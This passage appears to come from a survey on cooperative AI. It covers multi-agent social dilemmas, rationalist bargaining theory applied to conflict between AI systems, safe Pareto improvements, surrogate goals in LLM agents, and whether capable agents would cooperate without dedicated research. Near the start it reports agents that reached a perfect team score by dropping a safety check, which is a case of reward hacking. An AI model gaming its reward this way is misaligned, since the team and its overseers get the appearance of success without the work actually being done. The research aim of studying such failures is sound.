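When the cost is 0.10, the query earns the team a reward of 1, but the agent making it gives up 0.45, so an agent whose share of the reward is less than 45% loses by making it. The two agents' shares add up to 1, so if the cost is above 0.15, no division of the reward gives both a selfish reason to make the effort.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Nemotron-3 Ultra switched from not querying to querying almost exactly where the formula predicts. Claude Opus 4.8 had a similar threshold but still queried in 46% of the cases where querying lowered its payoff, and Claude Fable 5 did so in 98%. Both could identify the choice with the higher payoff without error, so they weren't misreading the incentive. How credit is divided therefore affects effort in some models but hardly affects it in others, at least before any training on the game.

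### From trained games to ordinary work

Malenfant also optimised models for the whole team's score, which gives the most direct evidence on whether what they learn carries over to changed conditions. The method, GEPA, rewrites a model's instructions based on its scores and leaves its weights unchanged. It raised the success rate of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 from 22% to 100%, while queries fell from 51% to 0.3%. The model had stopped checking for danger because Malenfant had designed the game so that the option with the highest stated value was always the unsafe one.

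Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant broke the pattern and to zero when he reversed it. With the original instructions, success was 89% and 100% under the same changes. The agents had earned a perfect team score even though they no longer did the cooperative part of the job. When Malenfant instead credited a query only if the result was better than in a replay of the same episode without that query, success stayed at 100% under all three patterns. He also trained the weights of some smaller models, but on worked examples and target actions rather than the team's reward.

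Piche and colleagues varied the opponents but not the game, so their results don't show whether an agent trained on Trust-and-Split would behave differently when booking a venue or sharing a server. It is also uncertain whether the method transfers to other models, since all three runs of Olmo3 7B with the settings used for Qwen broke down into malformed text.

Some of the method's requirements would be hard to meet in ordinary work. Training uses the co-player's advantage estimates, which a competitor is unlikely to share, although the finished agent doesn't need them. Reciprocity also requires repeated meetings and a way to tell who defected. Defecting in return punishes only the defector when there are two players, but in a group of ten drawing on one pool it also punishes the eight who did nothing wrong. Duque and colleagues applied Advantage Alignment to a Melting Pot version of Harvest,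 but with small networks. The survey describes generalisation to other team sizes as under-studied for language-model teams.

Piche and colleagues open with a real social dilemma: AI companies' crawlers gathered training data so aggressively that they took small code-hosting sites offline. The crawlers exchanged no messages, could not see each other's rewards and had no obvious way to punish a particular offender, so an agent that had learned tit-for-tat in Trust-and-Split would have had little chance to use it.

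## Social dilemmas and bargaining failure as models of conflict between AI systems

An agent that plays tit-for-tat has to know what counts as defection. This is clear in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where only one outcome counts as cooperation and the difficulty is that each player is tempted to defect. Two states dividing a disputed territory face a different difficulty. Many divisions would be better for both than a war, but the states prefer different divisions and may fail to agree on any, which leaves both worse off. This is a bargaining failure. An agent that has learned to resist the temptation to defect hasn't necessarily learned to avoid bargaining failures, so the safety value of research on social dilemmas depends partly on which difficulty is more typical of conflict between powerful AI systems.

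### Why a settlement nearly always exists

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational states ever fight, given that war destroys things they could have shared. Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning all of it, and each loses 10 in the fighting either way. War is then worth $50 - 10 = 40$ to each side, so both prefer any split that gives each more than 40.

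More generally, set the value of the prize to 1, let $p$ be A's chance of winning, and let $c_A$ and $c_B$ be the costs of fighting. Both sides prefer peace if A's share $x$ satisfies

$$p - c_A < x < p + c_B.$$

The range of settlements that both sides prefer to war is as wide as their combined costs of fighting, so a more destructive war leaves more room for agreement. This result assumes that the prize is divisible and that neither side likes gambling for its own sake. Under those assumptions, an explanation of war has to show why the two sides reached none of the settlements in this range, not just that a state expected to gain from fighting.

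Clifton applies this reasoning to artificial general intelligences in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* He calls conflict costly if every agent involved would have preferred some other outcome. Rational agents can end up in costly conflict because they have private information, cannot commit to a settlement, or miscoordinate. Clifton argues informally that these causes cover all but a few implausible cases.

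Fearon listed the first two causes and, less confidently, stakes that cannot be divided, such as a throne. Powell (2006) replied that indivisible stakes are a commitment problem. Two countries could let a trusted simulation of the war decide who gets a holy site instead of fighting over it, but the loser must be bound to accept the result. Fearon left out miscoordination because he assumed that states find an efficient equilibrium whenever one exists.

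### Private information

Suppose A's cost of fighting is still 10, but A knows only that B's is 10 with probability 0.3 and 40 with probability 0.7. A makes a single offer, and B either accepts it or fights. War is worth 40 to a B with low costs and 10 to a B with high costs, so these are the smallest offers each would accept.

| A's offer to B | If B's cost is 10 | If B's cost is 40 | A's expected payoff | Chance of war |
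|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | B accepts, A keeps 60 | B accepts, A keeps 60 | 60 | 0% |
| 10 | B fights, A gets 40 | B accepts, A keeps 90 | 75 | 30% |

The low offer is better for A, as it would be whenever the chance of high costs was above 40%. If A is rational, it therefore runs a 30% risk of a war that leaves each side with 40, when an even split would have given each 50.

B can't prevent this by announcing that its costs are low. If A believed the announcement, B would make it even if its costs were high, because it would then collect 40 instead of 10. Fearon showed that in a model of this kind, announcements that cost nothing generally leave the risk of war unchanged. Costly signals such as mobilising troops are more convincing, but can make war more likely.

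Proof would work better, because A could offer 45 to a B that proved its costs were low and 10 to any other B, which would prevent war and leave nobody worse off. But proof can reveal too much. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russia's leaders thought victory almost certain, while Japan's chief of staff thought the odds were even. Japan had better intelligence about both armies, but the Russians had no reason to believe its claims, and states rarely publish their war plans because an enemy who knows them fights better. Clifton suggests that AI systems might avoid this problem by letting copies of themselves inspect each other and report back only what the bargain requires.

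This situation has little in common with the Prisoner's Dilemma. There is no earlier conduct to reciprocate, and A's mistake, if it is one, is to gamble on what it doesn't know. Concern for B would lead A to prefer the safe offer only if A gave B's payoff a weight of more than about 0.71, slightly above the 2/3 needed for an agent to cooperate with a cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

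Now suppose that both sides know everything and war would cost each of them 10, but A's chance of winning will fall from 50% this year to 10% next year. War is worth 40 to A now and nothing next year, so B could then keep the whole prize. B would promise A 45 to avoid a war now, since B would keep 55 instead of the 40 it expects from fighting. But next year B will have no reason to honour the promise. A foresees this, so it attacks this year.

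*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* makes this argument about states, claiming that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a commitment problem too, and Clifton uses it as the classic example. Both prisoners would sign a binding contract to cooperate if they could. Research on social dilemmas is therefore most relevant to conflict caused by commitment problems. Contracts that the environment enforces automatically, like those of Christoffersen and colleagues, are a direct remedy for these problems.

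### Incompatible commitments

Stronger commitments don't help if the parties commit to different things. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use a version of Chicken with these payoffs:

| | Player 2 dares | Player 2 swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| Player 1 swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

If player 2 swerves with probability $q$, daring is worth $5q - 9(1-q)$ to player 1 and swerving is worth $3q + (1-q)$. Daring is better when $q$ exceeds 5/6. If each player is, say, 90% sure that the other will swerve, both dare and both get −9. Each has chosen sensibly given its beliefs, even though the game has at least one peaceful outcome in which neither player could gain by changing only its own action.

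A player that visibly commits to daring before the other chooses can expect 5, so both have reason to commit early. Clifton's 2020 agenda calls this a commitment race and compares it to drivers throwing out their steering wheels. Transparency can make the race safer, because the slower player may see the commitment in time and swerve. But it can also make the race more tempting, because a player has less reason to throw out the wheel if nobody can see it do so.

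Language models already make a related mistake. When Cobben and colleagues told models that the other side would swerve, the models crashed more often. This looked more like a failure to consider that the other side had received a similar message than like a rational gamble. Clifton's agenda warns that advanced systems may not be well described as rational agents. If so, a taxonomy of rational conflict covers only some of the ways they could end up fighting.

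### Preferences that leave less room for peace

The range of settlements also depends on what the agents want. Return to the prize of 100 with costs of 10 each, and suppose each side subtracts $s$ times the other's payoff from its own. A now accepts a share $x$ only if

$$x - s(100 - x) \ge 40 - 40s, \quad\text{so}\quad x \ge \frac{40 + 60s}{1+s}.$$

Without spite, any share between 40 and 60 is acceptable to both sides. With $s = 1/2$, the range shrinks to between about 47 and 53, and at $s = 1$ only an even split remains. Moderate spite therefore need not cause a war by itself, but it leaves less room for the errors and gambles described above. A taste for risk has a similar effect.

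Clifton also describes unforgiving agents, which would rather punish a counterpart forever than accept a settlement they dislike. If two such agents prefer different settlements, they behave as if they had made incompatible commitments, although neither chose to commit. Selecting agents for outscoring their opponents might produce this kind of spite.

Leaders can also enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. Fearon considers such wars important but sets them aside as a separate case. If AI systems fought over resources and people suffered most of the damage, the losses that the systems took into account could be small, which would narrow the range of settlements they preferred to fighting.

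### Two fair norms and no agreement

Agents can fail to agree even if they are neither selfish nor spiteful. Suppose two agents can settle on payoffs of (6, 2) or (3, 3), and otherwise get (0, 0). The first option has the larger sum (8 rather than 6), while the second gives more to the worse-off agent (3 rather than 2). If one agent insists on the largest sum and the other on the highest minimum, and each punishes departures from its own norm, both get nothing.

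In this game, agents have no incentive to defect, because an agent that leaves an agreed settlement gets 0. Stronger reciprocity would therefore not make agreement any safer, and it can do harm if an agent mistakes another's different idea of fairness for cheating.

Stastny and colleagues, in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, studied this problem by training agents separately, as rival developers would, and then letting them meet. They distinguish this "cross-play" from self-play, in which agents meet the partners they trained with. Two of their four games, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, are social dilemmas with one obvious cooperative outcome. The other two are asymmetric bargaining problems, although the modified Coin Game is a social dilemma too:

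- In a repeated matrix game, both players must pick the same option to get anything. One option pays (4, 1) and the other (2, 2).
- In a modified Coin Game, two coins appear at a time. The players can take one only by stepping on it together, which gives the largest total but benefits one player more. Only the player whose colour matches can take the other coin, so a pair that cares about equality will sometimes let the worse-off player have it.

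Tossing a fair coin between the two options is a third defensible norm in the matrix game. It maximises the product of the players' average payoffs, as the Nash bargaining solution recommends.

The researchers used LOLA and a tit-for-tat agent of the kind described earlier, which switches between two prepared policies. Here the cooperative policy maximised a measure of welfare, either the sum of rewards or that sum minus a penalty for inequality, and the punishing policy minimised the co-player's reward.

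In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the original Coin Game, independently trained agents usually cooperated. In the bargaining games, they did slightly worse than in self-play if they had the same measure of welfare, and much worse if they had different ones. LOLA has no explicit measure of welfare, but different training runs in the matrix game settled on different options, and agents from those runs then failed to coordinate with each other. Good self-play results in the Prisoner's Dilemma did not reveal this problem.

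The paper then tests "norm-adaptive" agents, which have a set of acceptable norms instead of one. Each agent starts with one norm from its set. If the co-player's behavior fits a different norm in the set, the agent picks a norm again at random. It punishes only behavior that fits none of the norms in the set. The table shows results for the modified Coin Game, where 1 is the best possible result as judged by one of the two norms and 0 is a complete breakdown.

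| First player accepts | Second player accepts sum only | Second player accepts equality norm only | Second player accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Equality norm only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Two rigid agents with different norms scored 0.12 in one arrangement but 0.92 when they swapped norms. This is probably because, after the swap, each agent's norm benefited the other. The agent that gained more from the shared coins had a norm favouring equality, and the agent that gained less had a norm favouring a large total. If so, differing norms are dangerous mainly when each side's norm benefits that side, and a developer competing with others has reason to choose such a norm.

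Making the first player flexible raised the score from 0.12 to 0.91. But a flexible agent is exploitable, because it ends up with whatever norm a rigid co-player insists on. The paper proves that this problem is not specific to the algorithm. In the example with (6, 2) and (3, 3), suppose each agent's policy belongs to a stable pair of policies that reaches the settlement that agent prefers. The first agent can get at most 3 against the second agent's policy, because the best reply to that policy earns 3. Likewise, the second agent can get at most 2 against the first agent's policy. When two unexploitable agents with these norms meet, they therefore get at most (3, 2), and possibly nothing. To do better, at least one must be willing to give way, which a co-player can exploit.

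The agents were small networks that had access to each other's rewards and chose from hand-written norms. The researchers also discarded some training runs, including runs in the matrix game that were meant to maximise the sum but learned the equal option. Still, the contrast between the two kinds of game doesn't depend on exact scores. Any method that reaches one of several good outcomes by chance in training is likely to have this problem when its agents interact with agents they weren't trained with.

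An agent's success in dividing goods isn't evidence that it can handle a conflict between norms. In Trust-and-Split, the coin-splitting game of Piche and colleagues, letting the winning hand take every coin satisfies both norms because the hands are random, so agents trained on the game never have to choose between them.

### Making failure less costly

Another remedy is to limit the damage if agents fail to agree. A safe Pareto improvement is a change made to a game in advance that leaves every player at least as well off as in the original game, however they would have played it.

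Sauerberg and Oesterheld construct one for the game of Chicken above. Player 2 gets a further action, Concede, which pays player 1 8 and player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never choose it in ordinary play because swerving always pays more. But its total of 8 is higher than the 6 available from the other peaceful outcomes, so the players can share the gain. They agree to choose "Dare" or "Swerve" only as words, and bind themselves to carry out a fixed combination of actions and payments for each pair of words. The new payoffs are:

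| | Player 2 says Dare | Player 2 says Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 says Dare | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| Player 1 says Swerve | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

If player 1 says Dare and player 2 says Swerve, for example, player 2 concedes and player 1 gives it 3 of the 8. If both say Dare, they actually crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, for an average payoff of −2.

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so a player should still dare only if the other is more than 5/6 likely to swerve. Both players can expect the new game to go as the old one would have, and no outcome is worse than before. They can therefore accept the new game without agreeing on who would have swerved in the old one, which they could not settle.

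The argument assumes that players treat a game with rescaled payoffs as the same game, never choose an action that another always beats, and can jointly bind themselves before play, in this case to payments as well. The Center on Long-Term Risk adds that the framework relies on agents being transparent to one another. Players may also have to bargain over which improvement to adopt. In tests on randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments made improvements more common and larger, but tended to make choosing among them harder.

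*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) constructs improvements by "renegotiation", in which the agents' programs first make their usual choices and then, if the result is inefficient, replace it with one that is better for both. In the fairness example, the agents could agree that incompatible demands lead to (3, 3) with probability 1/3 and otherwise to nothing, which gives each agent 1 on average instead of 0. But this changes the incentives unless the other payoffs change too. By insisting against a stubborn co-player, the first agent now loses only 2 instead of 3, so it has more reason to insist. The rescaling in the Chicken example avoids this by improving the other outcomes in proportion.

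### Surrogate goals in language models

A surrogate goal applies the same idea to threats. Suppose a rival threatens to spend $100 on hostile advertising unless Bob's AI agent leaves a market. Bob can give his agent an additional goal of preventing the rival from burning $100 of its own money, and make the agent care about this as much as about preventing the advertising. The rival can now threaten to burn the money instead, at the same cost and with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and the rival carries out this threat, Bob loses nothing.

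Unlike a policy of never giving in, a surrogate goal leaves the rival's leverage intact, so the rival has no reason to resist the change. But the rival must believe that the agent really has the goal, and the agent must care about the burned money as much as about the advertising. If the agent cares less about the money, the rival will keep making the harmful threat. Even if the agent cares equally about both, the rival is indifferent between the two threats, so Bob may also want the agent to give in to harmful threats slightly less often, though this risks more harm if a rival overlooks the surrogate.

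Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to give language models a surrogate goal. They used 101 scenarios, which GPT-4 generated and the researchers then filtered and corrected by hand. Each has an ordinary threat, an equally costly threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas. In one scenario, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant unless its owner buys a place in the company's directory. The researchers sampled 20 decisions per scenario and compared how often a model gave in to the burning threat with how often the unmodified model gave in to the ordinary one.

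They compared four methods:

- a prompt that explains the surrogate goal;
- fine-tuning on answers that treat both threats alike;
- a three-step procedure in which the model first detects a burning threat, then translates it into an ordinary one, and finally answers the translation in a fresh context that contains no trace of the original;
- the same procedure with a model fine-tuned for the translation.

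Fine-tuning and a three-step procedure matched the intended behaviour about equally well, and both did far better than the prompt. The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects, as one would expect, since it doesn't change a model's ordinary answers when the first step finds no threat to burn money. The researchers tested for side effects partly with 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat.

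The experiment shows that a model can be made to respond the same way to two threats, but it does not show that rivals would switch to the harmless one. The bargaining is also very limited, because the agent can only give in or refuse. In preliminary tests, some models never gave in and others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones, so the researchers had to write elaborate prompts to get behaviour worth preserving. They did the fine-tuning in April 2024 on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models, so the ranking of the methods may no longer hold.

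### What social dilemmas still capture

Many important conflicts have the form of a social dilemma. Clifton's 2020 agenda warns about the limits of simple games, but it also says that many of the failures it covers can be understood as mutual defection, such as arms races, overuse of common resources and pollution. Spending on AI safety can work the same way. If a company spends 1 on safety and this reduces its own and its rival's expected losses by 0.6 each, the pair gains 0.2 but the company that paid is 0.4 worse off. Both companies may then spend nothing, even though they agree on which outcome would be better.

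Parties to a social dilemma begin bargaining when they try to escape it by agreement. Rivals in an arms race, for example, may all want limits but disagree about how strict the limits should be, who should cut most, and how much to reveal about what they already have. Private information and incompatible demands may explain their failure to sign a treaty better than the Prisoner's Dilemma, which explains why they race.

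Even the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma contains a bargaining problem, though the game's symmetry makes it easy to overlook. Both players do better than under permanent defection if one gives in to the extorter described earlier, which demands to defect unpunished every fourth round. Both also do better under full cooperation, but the extorting player prefers the first outcome and the other player prefers the second. Full cooperation seems the obvious choice because it treats identical players identically. It would seem less obvious if one player were stronger or had more to lose.

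Cleanup likewise doesn't specify who should clean or how often. A group that trains together can settle this by trial and error, so its collective return doesn't show whether its members could reach an agreement with agents used to a different division of the work. Researchers could test this without a new game by making cleaning reduce some players' rewards more than others' and mixing agents from separate training runs.

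## Whether highly capable agents would cooperate without dedicated research

Fighting wastes resources, so two agents clever enough to fight a devastating war might also be clever enough to find a settlement that both prefer. If so, research on cooperation between AI systems would address a problem that the systems will solve themselves.

### The optimistic argument

A war over the prize of 100 in the earlier dispute would waste 20, so agents that can find and enforce a settlement have 20 to gain between them.

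AI systems may also have ways of reaching agreement that states lack. Clifton suggests that two systems could inspect copies of each other, or perform a "value handshake", in which they build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. Neither would then have to trust the other to keep its promise, because the successor would be in charge.

Game theory partly supports the view that highly capable agents would cooperate without dedicated research. Clifton cites a 2010 result by Kalai and colleagues for games in which the players have no private information. If the players can make commitments that depend on each other's commitments, and can randomise jointly, they can reach any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself alone. An outcome is efficient if no alternative would be better for everyone. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is one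 such outcome.

Allan Dafoe, lead author of *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, coined the name "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) for the idea that sufficiently advanced AI systems will be extremely good at cooperating with one another. The hypothesis is about the ability to cooperate, so it doesn't require the systems to be kind. An optimist can add that such systems would do their own research on bargaining, and would understand their designs better than anyone does today.

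### When work on conflict would make a difference

Clifton sets out conditions for technical work on conflict to reduce the risk. Both of the following have to hold, though either half of each is enough:

- Agents capable of starting a conflict that is costly to them are not always capable of avoiding it, or the conflict is not costly by their own standards.
- Intent alignment does not prevent every conflict that the overseers would reject on reflection, or developers can make conflict less likely even if intent alignment fails.

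These conditions leave out wars that people knowingly order without good reason, since better technical design would not change the orders.

Being able to attack a power grid does not guarantee being able to prove peaceful intentions, because the two take different skills. Two rival states might have AI systems that can each disable the other state's power grid but cannot read the other system's code. If each state suspected the other of preparing an attack, and neither could prove that it wasn't, they might fight even though both would prefer a truce.

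The second half requires unusual preferences. Suppose a developer keeps whichever agents beat their opponents by the widest margin, and the agents it keeps value their own payoff minus 1.5 times their rival's. In the dispute over 100, each would then need at least 52 to prefer a settlement to war, so no division would satisfy both. Clifton considers such extreme spite unlikely. The milder spite described earlier is a more realistic concern.

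Intent alignment could be insufficient for cooperation if two governments rely on loyal AI negotiators. Suppose the negotiators are dividing a prize worth 100, and each can either insist on 55 or be flexible. Two flexible negotiators split the prize equally, a flexible one accepts 45 from one that insists, and two that insist cause a war worth 40 to each side. If $q$ is the chance that the other side is flexible, insisting is worth $55q + 40(1-q)$ and being flexible is worth $50q + 45(1-q)$, so insisting is better when $q$ exceeds 1/2. If each negotiator expects the other to be flexible with a probability above 1/2, both will insist and start a war that neither government wanted, even though both are trying to serve their governments.

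Even if a system ends up with goals its developers never intended, it might be less spiteful if they had removed contests that reward harming rivals from its early training. People could then have prevented a war between it and another system despite losing control of it. This would matter most to those who worry about outcomes worse than extinction. Whether people should want misaligned systems to cooperate is a separate question.

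The conditions show where research on conflict could help, but not how likely any of these scenarios is. That research also need not be in MARL. Training experiments could reveal which environments produce spite, but solving the negotiators' problem may require better theory about commitments more than better agents.

### Why commitment and disclosure may fail

Clifton gives three reasons why capable agents might still fail to use the tools that the optimistic argument relies on.

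Early in the development of AGI, strategic pressure can discourage agents from building transparent successors, because designing one takes time and a rival may pull ahead in the meantime. Suppose that staying opaque carries a 30% risk of a war that would set an agent back by 10% of the total at stake, an average loss of 3%, and that transparency would remove this risk. Suppose also that any peaceful settlement gives each side a share equal to its chance of winning a war. Becoming transparent then benefits the agent only if the delay lowers its chance of winning by less than 3 percentage points. If both sides slowed down together, neither would fall behind, so the decision to build transparent systems can itself be a social dilemma. Dafoe, who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, describes this kind of pressure in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He argues that a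 group can ignore a new technology until a competitor gains an advantage from it, and then must adopt it or lose resources to the competitor.

Another reason is that early systems might be able to start a war before they can design a successor, examine another system's inner workings or foresee how their own reasoning could lead to conflict. They might then be little better than people at solving problems of trust.

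Third, verifying some facts may take too many resources. A complex agent's willingness to fight may have no short description, so a rival could discover it only by running computationally intensive simulations of what the agent would do in many situations. Greater capability may not solve this, because the agent being inspected becomes more complex too. Clifton's example is a meeting between complex civilisations in the far future.

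The first two reasons concern a period of transition, so they are compatible with the super-cooperative AGI hypothesis if it describes mature systems. An optimist who accepts these reasons must argue that no irreversible conflict will occur before the necessary tools are ready. The two reasons also make present research look more relevant, since the systems in danger would be early ones, which are more likely to resemble today's.

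Incompatible commitments would remain a danger even if commitment and disclosure were perfect. Clifton suggests layers of conditional commitments as a partial remedy. If two agents' first demands clash, a second bargaining procedure takes over, and a third if that one fails. But this works only if the agents have compatible procedures at some level, and they may disagree about those too.

### Revealing secrets on condition

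When agents can prove private facts about themselves, a rival can sometimes infer even the facts they would prefer to keep secret, an effect economists call unravelling. Suppose an agent's chance of winning a war is 70%, 50% or 30%, and its rival considers these equally likely. If the rival assumes a silent agent has the average chance, 50%, an agent with a 70% chance gains by proving its strength. The average among the rest is then 40%, so an agent with a 50% chance gains by proving its strength too. The rival can then conclude that any agent still silent has a 30% chance.

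Unravelling stops if proving a claim reveals information that the other side can exploit. For example, A might have a 60% chance of winning a war over a prize worth 100 because of a secret weapon, but revealing the weapon would let B build a defence that cuts this chance to 30%. If fighting costs each side 10, war is worth 50 to A while the weapon is secret and 20 once B has built the defence, so A has good reason not to reveal it.

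Conditional disclosure offers a way out:

1. B commits to settling the dispute by a lottery, which A will win with whatever probability A can prove it would have won the war.
2. B also commits not to use what it learns about the weapon against A.
3. A reveals its strength, and the lottery replaces the war.

A now expects 60 instead of 50, and B expects 40 instead of 30. B can agree before it knows how strong A is, because at any given odds the lottery is worth 10 more to B than a war.

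In 2022, Clifton and Anthony DiGiovanni showed that agents that can make disclosures and commitments of this kind always have an efficient equilibrium available, even with private information. Clifton concludes that if such agents fight over something that conditional disclosure could have settled, either such disclosure was not feasible or they failed to coordinate on the peaceful equilibrium.

This conclusion depends on conditions that are hard to meet in practice. A must prove how strong it is, and B must be sure that the copy it inspects is the system it will face. B must also bind itself not to exploit what it learns, which it cannot easily forget.

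The result also doesn't determine how the parties should divide the gains. In the earlier example of private information, A would give more to a B that proved its costs were low, but it would refuse to always split the prize equally, because it can already expect 75 without disclosure. A B with high costs would much rather have the equal split. The agents still have to bargain over the terms of disclosure, and that bargaining can fail too.

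### When partial progress makes conflict worse

Clifton warns that improving agents' ability to make commitments could do harm, even if perfect commitment would prevent many conflicts. More credible commitments could encourage agents to make threats more often, and the losses from threats they carry out could outweigh the gains.

A simple model shows how. An agent demands 20 from a target and can bind itself to attack if the target refuses. An attack costs the target 50 and the attacker 10. Bluffs are so common that the target ignores any threat it can't verify, but it pays if it can verify that the agent is bound. If the chance of verification is $k$, committing to the threat is worth

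$$20k - 10(1-k) = 30k - 10$$

to the agent, so it makes the threat only when $k$ exceeds 1/3.

| Chance that the target can verify the threat | Value of committing to the threat | Does the agent commit? | Average loss to both from attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −1 | No | 0 |
| 50% | 5 | Yes | 30 |
| 90% | 17 | Yes | 6 |
| 100% | 20 | Yes | 0 |

Raising the chance of verification from 30% to 50% raises the average loss from 0 to 30. Raising it further reduces the loss, but only perfect verification eliminates it, and the target then pays 20 every time. These numbers depend on the target ignoring unverified threats, and they would be different if the target could commit never to pay.

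In the gridworld experiments of Christoffersen and colleagues, the environment enforces every contract, which corresponds to perfect credibility in the model. The experiments therefore cannot show whether contracts that agents can verify or enforce only half the time would be better than none. Researchers could vary how reliably contracts are enforced and let agents commit to threats as well as payments.

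### Optimising against a world that responds

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, challenge the assumption that greater capability will bring cooperation. They call AI development "solipsistic" when developers treat the world as a fixed source of data that does not react to the system. Developers train a language model on a fixed collection of text, adjust it using a fixed model of human preferences, and score it on fixed tests. Once they deploy it, people, institutions and other AI systems change their behaviour in response.

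One example is a city where AI assistants make phantom restaurant bookings to secure tables for their users. In a simplified version, 100 people want to eat out and there are 80 tables. If each assistant sends one booking request, 80% of users get a table. If a single assistant sends two requests, its user's chance rises to about 96%. But if every assistant does so, there are 200 requests for 80 tables. Each request succeeds 40% of the time, so a user gets at least one table about $1 - 0.6^2 = 64\%$ of the time. Because some users hold two tables, about 16 tables stay empty.

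Trivedi and colleagues call the difference between the two settings the train-test-deploy gap:

$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = J_{\text{train}}(\pi) - J_{\text{deploy}}(\pi).$$

$J_{\text{train}}$ is how well policy $\pi$ performs on past data, and $J_{\text{deploy}}$ is how well it performs after others have responded. For the policy of sending two requests, the gap between them is $96 - 64 = 32$ percentage points.

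They call optimisation self-undermining when a change that improves performance on past data makes performance after deployment worse. If $\theta$ describes the policy and $\pi_j$ the policy of another party, then

$$\frac{dJ_{\text{deploy}}}{d\theta} = \left.\frac{\partial J_{\text{deploy}}}{\partial \theta}\right|_{\text{others fixed}} + \sum_j \frac{\partial J_{\text{deploy}}}{\partial \pi_j}\,\frac{d\pi_j}{d\theta}.$$

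The first term is the direct benefit of the change, and the sum is the effect of others' responses. In the restaurant example, let $\theta$ be the probability that an assistant sends a second request, which starts at zero. The direct term is +0.16. If all the other assistants copy the change, their responses contribute −0.80, so the total is −0.64.

The paper proves that optimisation undermines itself if others' responses harm the system and are strong enough. This shows that the effect is possible, but not that it is common. Some responses help the system, such as when people learn to give an assistant clearer instructions.

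### Whether prediction would solve the problem

Trivedi and colleagues argue that even a highly capable system may fail to predict how others will respond, because a new system creates situations with no precedent in its data and others may react to the prediction itself. They point to financial markets, where traders remove a predictable pattern by exploiting it. They also argue that even a system with perfect foresight would lack the legitimacy to impose an outcome on people who had no part in choosing it.

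In the restaurant example, an assistant that correctly predicts that all the others will send two requests still does better by sending two, because its user's chance is 64% with two and 40% with one. Correct prediction therefore doesn't remove the conflict between individual and group interests. An enforceable agreement to send one request would remove it, so the question is again whether capable agents can make such agreements.

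Trivedi and colleagues also use the word "cooperation" in a way that limits the challenge to the super-cooperative AGI hypothesis. They mean the process by which a society selects good equilibria and avoids bad ones, which can include competition. For example, booking only one table could be a stable convention if restaurants refused customers who booked twice. Assistants that made bookings hard to trace could push the city into a worse equilibrium in which everybody books twice. No single assistant can be cooperative in this sense, so the conclusion that an isolated superintelligence would not be cooperative follows partly from the definition. Agents could be excellent at making deals with one another and still leave society in a bad equilibrium.

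Another argument against the need for dedicated research is that competition will make AI systems cooperative, because users will abandon uncooperative systems and regulators will reject them. Trivedi and colleagues respond that such selection favours cooperation only under certain conditions, including repeated dealings with identifiable partners, effective reputations and enough time before serious damage occurs. Some of these conditions may not hold for AI systems, which may deal with each other anonymously and which developers can retrain or deploy under another name.

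The evidence on whether more capable agents cooperate better is mixed. The paper cites findings that language models retaliate unforgivingly in repeated social dilemmas, and argues that if scale were enough to solve the problem, such failures should diminish as capability grows. But Cobben and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's general capability and how well its choices served both players, which supports neither steady improvement nor steady decline. Some of the paper's own evidence favours the view that capable agents would cooperate without dedicated research. Pricing agents that arrive at high prices without instructions to collude have overcome a social dilemma among sellers, although their customers pay more as a result.

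The paper's case for studying agents together does not depend on whether highly capable agents would cooperate without dedicated research. It calls for "dynamic evaluation", in which the other parties adapt to the system under test. Melting Pot uses fixed background agents, so it cannot show how other parties would adapt to a system after deployment. Trivedi and colleagues want test designers to specify how the other parties learn, how deeply each models the others and which kind of equilibrium the test should measure. MARL has methods for all of this, but the simulated parties would still have to respond as real ones do.

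### Help from aligned advisers

Some researchers expect alignment to provide the help needed for cooperation, even if capability alone does not. *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020) argues that aligning one system with one person or institution would not make a world of many people and many systems safe. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that aligned systems could help people negotiate or draft agreements. He saw two default routes from aligning single systems to managing many. Firms and governments could use aligned AI much as they use human staff, and systems representing individuals could take part in markets and democracies.

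Christiano considered it very important to improve institutions and to make AI relatively better at tasks that help guide society, and he did not claim that alignment would solve everything. He disagreed with Critch partly about which technical research would contribute to these goals, and he asked which specific risks the existing approaches would not address.

Critch replied that giving everyone a more powerful representative does not automatically make society healthier. Disputes over what the systems are doing, and whether it is fair, could add to political instability and competitive pressure. He wanted developers to make systems transparent and recognisably fair from the start, rather than hope that aligned systems would later redesign themselves that way because their users needed it.

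The restaurant assistants illustrate the disagreement. Each serves its user faithfully by sending two requests. An assistant that could draft a binding agreement among all users would recommend sending one, as Christiano's argument suggests, but without any means of enforcement it would keep recommending two. Whether alignment is enough therefore depends partly on institutions that no single assistant controls.

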